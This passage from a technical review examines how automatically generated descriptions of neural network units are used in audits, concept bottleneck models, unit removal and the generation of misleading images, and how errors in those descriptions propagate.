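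Features can also interfere with each other. If a photograph shows a dog on a ship and both neurons have an activation of 1, the car feature gets a value of 2.5, although there is no car. Such interference is less likely in real layers, which have hundreds of neurons, but a description based on images of single objects could miss it. Researchers can measure the total loss by replacing the original activations with the copy and checking how much the network's accuracy falls.

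The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Barez and colleagues list several known problems:

- Another training run with different random starting values can produce different features.
- Some features are dead, meaning they never activate.
- Several features can be near-duplicates of one another.
- A broad feature can split into narrower ones, or stop activating where a narrower feature takes over. An "animal" feature might then respond to every animal except elephants, and its label would be wrong in a way that its top-activating images don't reveal.

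Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorisation partly because autoencoder training is sensitive to its settings. Their method also has settings, such as the number of patterns, so its results still depend on the researcher's choices.

Large autoencoders also produce many more units to describe. The Top-K autoencoder that Bouanani and colleagues studied has a feature numbered 28,879. At six minutes per unit, describing 28,000 features with LINE would take nearly four months on the same hardware.

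A researcher can check whether a feature depends on the training run by training a second autoencoder from a different random start and looking for a feature that activates on the same images. If there is none, the description may still be accurate, but the feature was found in only one run and may not be a stable part of the network. This check matters most when other work relies on the features, as with concept bottleneck models, which classify images using described concepts.

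## Descriptions as a step inside larger methods, 2022 to 2026

Researchers also use descriptions as a step in larger tasks, such as finding units to inspect or remove, naming the inputs of a new classifier, and inventing images that a network will misclassify. A wrong description can affect every later step unless a test reveals the error.

### Finding units for faces and written words

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether blurring the faces in a training dataset stops networks from learning to detect faces. They applied it to units in 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, and to the same units in networks trained on the ordinary version. MILAN produced a phrase for each unit from its top-activating image regions. They searched these phrases for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then looked at the images for every unit whose phrase matched.

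The ordinary networks had 213 face units and the blurred ones had 142, a third fewer. Several units in the blurred networks seemed to respond more to women's faces or to Asian faces.

In this audit, MILAN's descriptions only produce a shortlist, so a person who looks at the images can reject a unit wrongly described as "faces". But the search misses any face unit that MILAN describes as "people", so the true numbers could be higher. The comparison also assumes that MILAN misses a similar share of face units in both groups.

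In another experiment, the researchers used MILAN to make a network less sensitive to misleading text. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 photographs each. Half the photographs had the correct class name in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to read the name instead of recognising the object. The test photographs had a random class name in the corner, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text.

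MILAN described 1,024 units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these 300 units alone and measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images. They then removed the units one after another, starting with those whose removal had lowered accuracy least.

Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, to 63.7%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. The researchers used those same photographs to decide how many units to remove. When they decided without them, the gain was 3.1 points. Ranking all 1,024 units by importance, regardless of their descriptions, gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped to find the right units.

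Hernandez and colleagues also removed units from an ImageNet classifier according to the wording of their descriptions. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal when they first removed units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". Hernandez and colleagues concluded that units for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important. However, units described with adjectives were most common in early layers, which all later layers depend on, so the position of the units could explain part of the effect.

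### Searching and auditing with SemanticLens

SemanticLens lets an auditor search for units by typing a concept, rather than by looking for words in finished descriptions. It computes a vector for each unit from the unit's top-activating images and returns the units whose vectors are closest to the concept's. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a search for "person" in a ResNet-50 found one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin. The dark-skin unit also contributed to the class "steel drum", which could indicate a fairness problem.

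For a full audit, someone writes a list of valid concepts for a class and a list of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious ones included palm trees, carts and Indian people. Each unit gets a score for its best match on each list. A separate technique traces a prediction back through the network to estimate how much the unit contributes to the class.

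The audit found that units for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to "ox". Dreyer and colleagues tested this with generated pictures that showed these things but no ox. When a picture showed only one of them, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from those of real ox photographs (AUC above 0.98). When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. This supports the audit, because the test measures the network's answers and doesn't rely on the names given to its units.

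Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found spurious or background concepts in all of them. This result also depends on which concepts the auditor considers valid. They treated snow as a problem for "shovel", but someone who wants to find snow shovels might not.

In their medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. The vectors came from WhyLesion-CLIP, the image–text model for skin lesions. They searched for signs that dermatologists use, such as a ragged border, and for artefacts reported in earlier work. They found units for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The plaster and reddened-skin units contributed strongly to the "other" class, and the ruler units contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

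They tried two ways to correct the network. The first removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. The second used the units' top-activating images to find training photographs with artefacts, discarded those photographs, and retrained the network with artefacts pasted onto random images. Both improved accuracy on clean test images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

Removing 40 units made the network only slightly less sensitive to artefacts that the researchers added to the test images. A red tint still lowered its accuracy on the "other" images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The descriptions helped to identify the problem and the photographs that caused it, but removing the listed units wasn't enough to fix it.

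The effect of the red tint is also surprising. Units for reddened skin had mainly supported "other", so a tint that acted through them should have made the network more likely to give that answer. The tint probably acted through units that the search hadn't labelled, or tinting the whole photograph may affect the network differently from reddened skin.

### Training units to match a name

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose second-to-last layer consists of units named after concepts. Its answer is a weighted sum of these units, so a user can see which concepts contributed to it. Earlier versions needed people to label each concept in the training images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 and CLIP-Dissect instead.

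This method reverses the usual order by starting with descriptions and then training units to match them. GPT-3 lists each class's important features, things often seen near it, and broader categories. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. The method then trains a unit for each remaining concept as a weighted sum of an existing network's outputs.

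Training adjusts the weights so that the unit's activations match CLIP's similarity scores for the concept. Training needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, so the researchers replace soft WPMI, CLIP-Dissect's usual score. They convert the activations and the CLIP scores to standard deviations from their means, cube them, and take the cosine similarity. An image three standard deviations above the mean then counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it as 1, so the score depends mainly on strong activations. The method drops any unit whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45.

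The ImageNet version used 4,505 concepts, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Across all five datasets, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence that the names are right, because even a badly named unit can carry useful information about the class. When Oikarinen and colleagues turned off the 0.45 filter, 82 more units stayed in the ImageNet model and accuracy remained 71.9%.

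Users can also edit the weights after reading the names. To change a wrong answer from "cricket" to "grasshopper", the researchers raised the weight from "a green color" to "grasshopper" and lowered the one to "cricket" by the same amount. Five such edits changed only ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected the answers for 38 validation images and made 17 others wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The researchers kept these edits because they improved accuracy, apparently on the same images, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

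Other mistakes come from the named units. For one photograph, the unit for "a hat" was active and the model answered "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. When the researchers set the unit to zero, the model correctly answered "strainer". A user can make this correction only after noticing that the photograph contains no hat.

### Naming features that a network already has

GPT-3 may suggest concepts that the existing network can't detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore start with the network in *Discover-then-Name*. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors for a large collection of unlabeled web images. Each feature has a direction in CLIP's space, and they name it with whichever of 20,000 common words has the text vector closest to that direction. They then train a classifier on the feature activations. The same named features can be used for several classification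 tasks.

The table shows accuracy with two versions of CLIP. The first row is an ordinary linear classifier, which uses CLIP's image vectors directly and has no named concepts:

| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Places365, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Places365, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 73.3% | 53.4% | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Label-free model | 67.5% | 49.0% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
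| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 79.5% | 55.1% |

Discover-then-Name is nearly as accurate as the ordinary classifier. But it classifies using only the activations, so shuffling the names would not change its accuracy.

Rao and colleagues tested the names separately by showing people the top-activating images of each feature. People judged the features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and the names were generally more accurate. Features were less consistent when their directions were further from the text vectors of their names. Some features had a clear common theme but the wrong name.

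Some of these errors come from the list of words. Two features got the name "bridge". When the researchers added more specific phrases to the list, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. A user who saw "Lisbon" in an explanation might wrongly conclude that the model had recognised the city.

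One experiment does test whether the names are useful. In the training images of the Waterbirds-100 dataset, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. The test images also include the opposite combinations. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with only five concepts per class, then kept or removed the ones related to birds:

| Test images | All concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
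|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts helped most on the combinations absent from training. If the names were arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why keeping these concepts helped and removing them did so much harm. The names don't have to be exact, though, because a duck feature called "goose" would still be kept.

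*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) automates this kind of decision for 4,096 directions in CLIP's weights. The method describes each direction with five concepts, and the language model GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how strongly those concepts relate to backgrounds or locations. The method then sets every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. No person inspects the images, so a wrong description or rating leads directly to a change in the network.

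*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) identified spurious features without text descriptions. People looked at images and heatmaps for 5,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and a feature, and judged 630 of the features spurious for their class. This avoids description errors but requires human work for each new network.

Both kinds of bottleneck model above also depend on CLIP to name their concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) presents a version that needs neither CLIP nor concept labels, and reports that it outperforms supervised models based on CLIP. Dropping CLIP removes one source of shared errors, but someone still has to check the new names.

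### Misleading images and object outlines

Gandelsman and colleagues described each CLIP neuron's direction as a weighted sum of common words, then used these descriptions to make pictures that CLIP misclassifies. If a neuron that helps CLIP recognise dogs also has "elephant" in its description, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP classify it as a dog.

To find such words, the method subtracts the text vector of the true class from that of the wrong class. It selects the 100 neurons whose directions align most strongly with the difference, then scores each word:

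score(word) = Σ (weight of the word in the neuron's description) × (alignment of the neuron with the difference).

Suppose "elephant" has a weight of 0.4 in one neuron with an alignment of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 in another with an alignment of 0.2. Its score is (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.22. A word can therefore rank highly because of one important neuron, even if it has little weight in the others.

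A language model uses the top 25 words to write scenes that include the true class, and an image generator draws them. The researchers then removed pictures that contained the wrong class or lacked the true one. The table shows how many of 100 generated pictures fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs:

| True class → wrong answer | Words from selected neurons | Words from random neurons | Words similar to the class difference |
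|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Most pictures failed, but in every row the descriptions led to more successes than the other sources of words. A wrong word does little harm here, because CLIP's output shows whether a picture worked. The failures are harder to interpret, because the language model may have left out a word or the generator may not have drawn it.

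The researchers also used the neurons to outline objects in photographs. They selected the 200 neurons whose directions aligned most strongly with the object's name, averaged their activation maps and applied a threshold. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested. Their method doesn't use the written descriptions, so errors in those descriptions can't affect it.

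### Agents that look for weaknesses

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA in two larger tasks. In the first, MAIA examined units of a dog breed classifier whose training images linked each breed to a background. It used its descriptions of the units to select those that responded to the breed regardless of the background, and the researchers trained a new final layer on the selected units. In the second, MAIA generated images to find bias in a classifier, such as kinds of image within a class that get unusually low scores. The result of this task is a description of the bias, and a person has to judge whether it is true.

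*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) compared MAIA with a newer agent, SAIA, on this second kind of task, using models built to rely on known attributes. For five models that required two attributes at once, SAIA identified both attributes in four cases and MAIA did so in none. For models that required at least one of two attributes, SAIA identified both in one case and MAIA did so in none.

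One of these models detected benches that were wooden or on a beach. SAIA's description was that it preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Traditional park benches are often wooden, so this description would predict many of the model's answers. But someone using it to correct the model might collect photographs of modern benches without varying whether the benches were wooden or on a beach.

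### Language models and monkey neurons

Descriptions have similar uses in language models. In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, generated descriptions for the neurons of a Llama model and built them into Monitor, a tool for inspecting the model. Users can see descriptions of the neurons active while the model answers, then strengthen or suppress groups of those neurons. The resulting change in the answer partly checks the descriptions. Descriptions aren't always necessary. To make a classifier of people's professions rely less on gender, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) selects the features that most affect gender accuracy on a balanced dataset. This requires gender labels, whereas a description could also draw attention to a problem that nobody had labelled.

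*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, May 2026) applied the approach to neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V4. A language model read captions of the 15 images that most activated each neuron and wrote a description, from which an image generator made new pictures. For 96.1% of the 205 V4 neurons, the best picture gave a response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images reached that level for 8.8% of neurons. In both cases, the researchers could rotate, resize and move an image to suit the neuron. The responses are predictions from a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings, so the monkeys never saw the new pictures. A description could pass this test even if it covers only some of what activates a neuron, because one successful picture is enough.

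### How errors carry over

An explanation might say that a model recognised a bird from its red head, white belly, black wings and long beak, and from a tree trunk. Raters accepted about 70% of Network Dissection's last-layer labels. If each of the five descriptions has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Even at 90% each, it is 59%.

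Not every method needs all its descriptions to be right, and the errors may not be independent. If CLIP names every unit, one confusion between two textures can produce many wrong names. The table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which the five descriptions are always right or wrong together:

| What the larger method needs | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
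| All five descriptions right | 17% | 70% |
| At least three right | 84% | 70% |
| At least one right | 99.8% | 70% |

An explanation that mentions five concepts needs all five to be right. A decision based on the general theme of several units may need only a majority. A search for misleading images can succeed with one good description, because the researcher can test many pictures and discard the failures. If descriptions tend to be wrong together, this helps in the first case but hurts in the other two, because extra descriptions no longer make up for a wrong one.

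Audits have a different difficulty because the units an auditor looks for are often rare. Suppose 20 of a layer's 1,000 units respond to rulers. Searching the descriptions for "ruler" finds 14 of them, but also returns 2% of the other 980 units, or about 20. The auditor gets a list of 34 units, fewer than half of which respond to rulers. By looking at the listed units' images, the auditor can rule out the 20 false alarms but can't recover the six units the search missed. If the auditor then disables the 14 correct units, the network may still detect rulers through those six.

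This could be one reason removing units from the melanoma classifier had so little effect. Another possible reason is superposition, which could spread information about an artefact over many units. In that case, even a correct list of every ruler unit would miss some of the model's information about rulers.

### Which errors a final test would reveal

Some of these methods end with a test that doesn't use the descriptions. Even then, the test may leave some errors undetected:

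| Use | Test of the result | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text units | Accuracy on images with misleading text | Some wrong descriptions among the removed units |
| Keeping only bird concepts | Accuracy on birds in unusual settings | Names of the wrong bird |
| Making misleading images | CLIP's answers | Wrong words in pictures that failed |
| Removing artefact units | Accuracy with artefacts added | Which of the units have wrong descriptions |
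| Explaining a bottleneck model's answer | Classification accuracy | Any wrong name |

The first four tests can at least show whether the intervention worked. The method in the last row is meant to produce an explanation, and prediction accuracy doesn't test whether that explanation is correct. For example, measuring accuracy on X-rays from the same hospital wouldn't reveal that the "lung opacity" description from the introduction is wrong.

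A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with descriptions shuffled among the units. If the result stays the same, it doesn't depend on the descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues ran a similar control using words from random neurons, and the number of successful pictures fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues ranked all units for a similar purpose.

When descriptions are used as explanations, someone has to test the named units directly. In one example, a label-free bottleneck model identified a red-headed woodpecker mainly from its "a red head" unit. The bird dataset has human annotations for 312 attributes, which Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately didn't use to train the model, so a researcher could compare each named unit with the matching annotation. This would reveal a "red head" unit that was equally active for birds with red wings, even if the model still named the woodpecker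 correctly.
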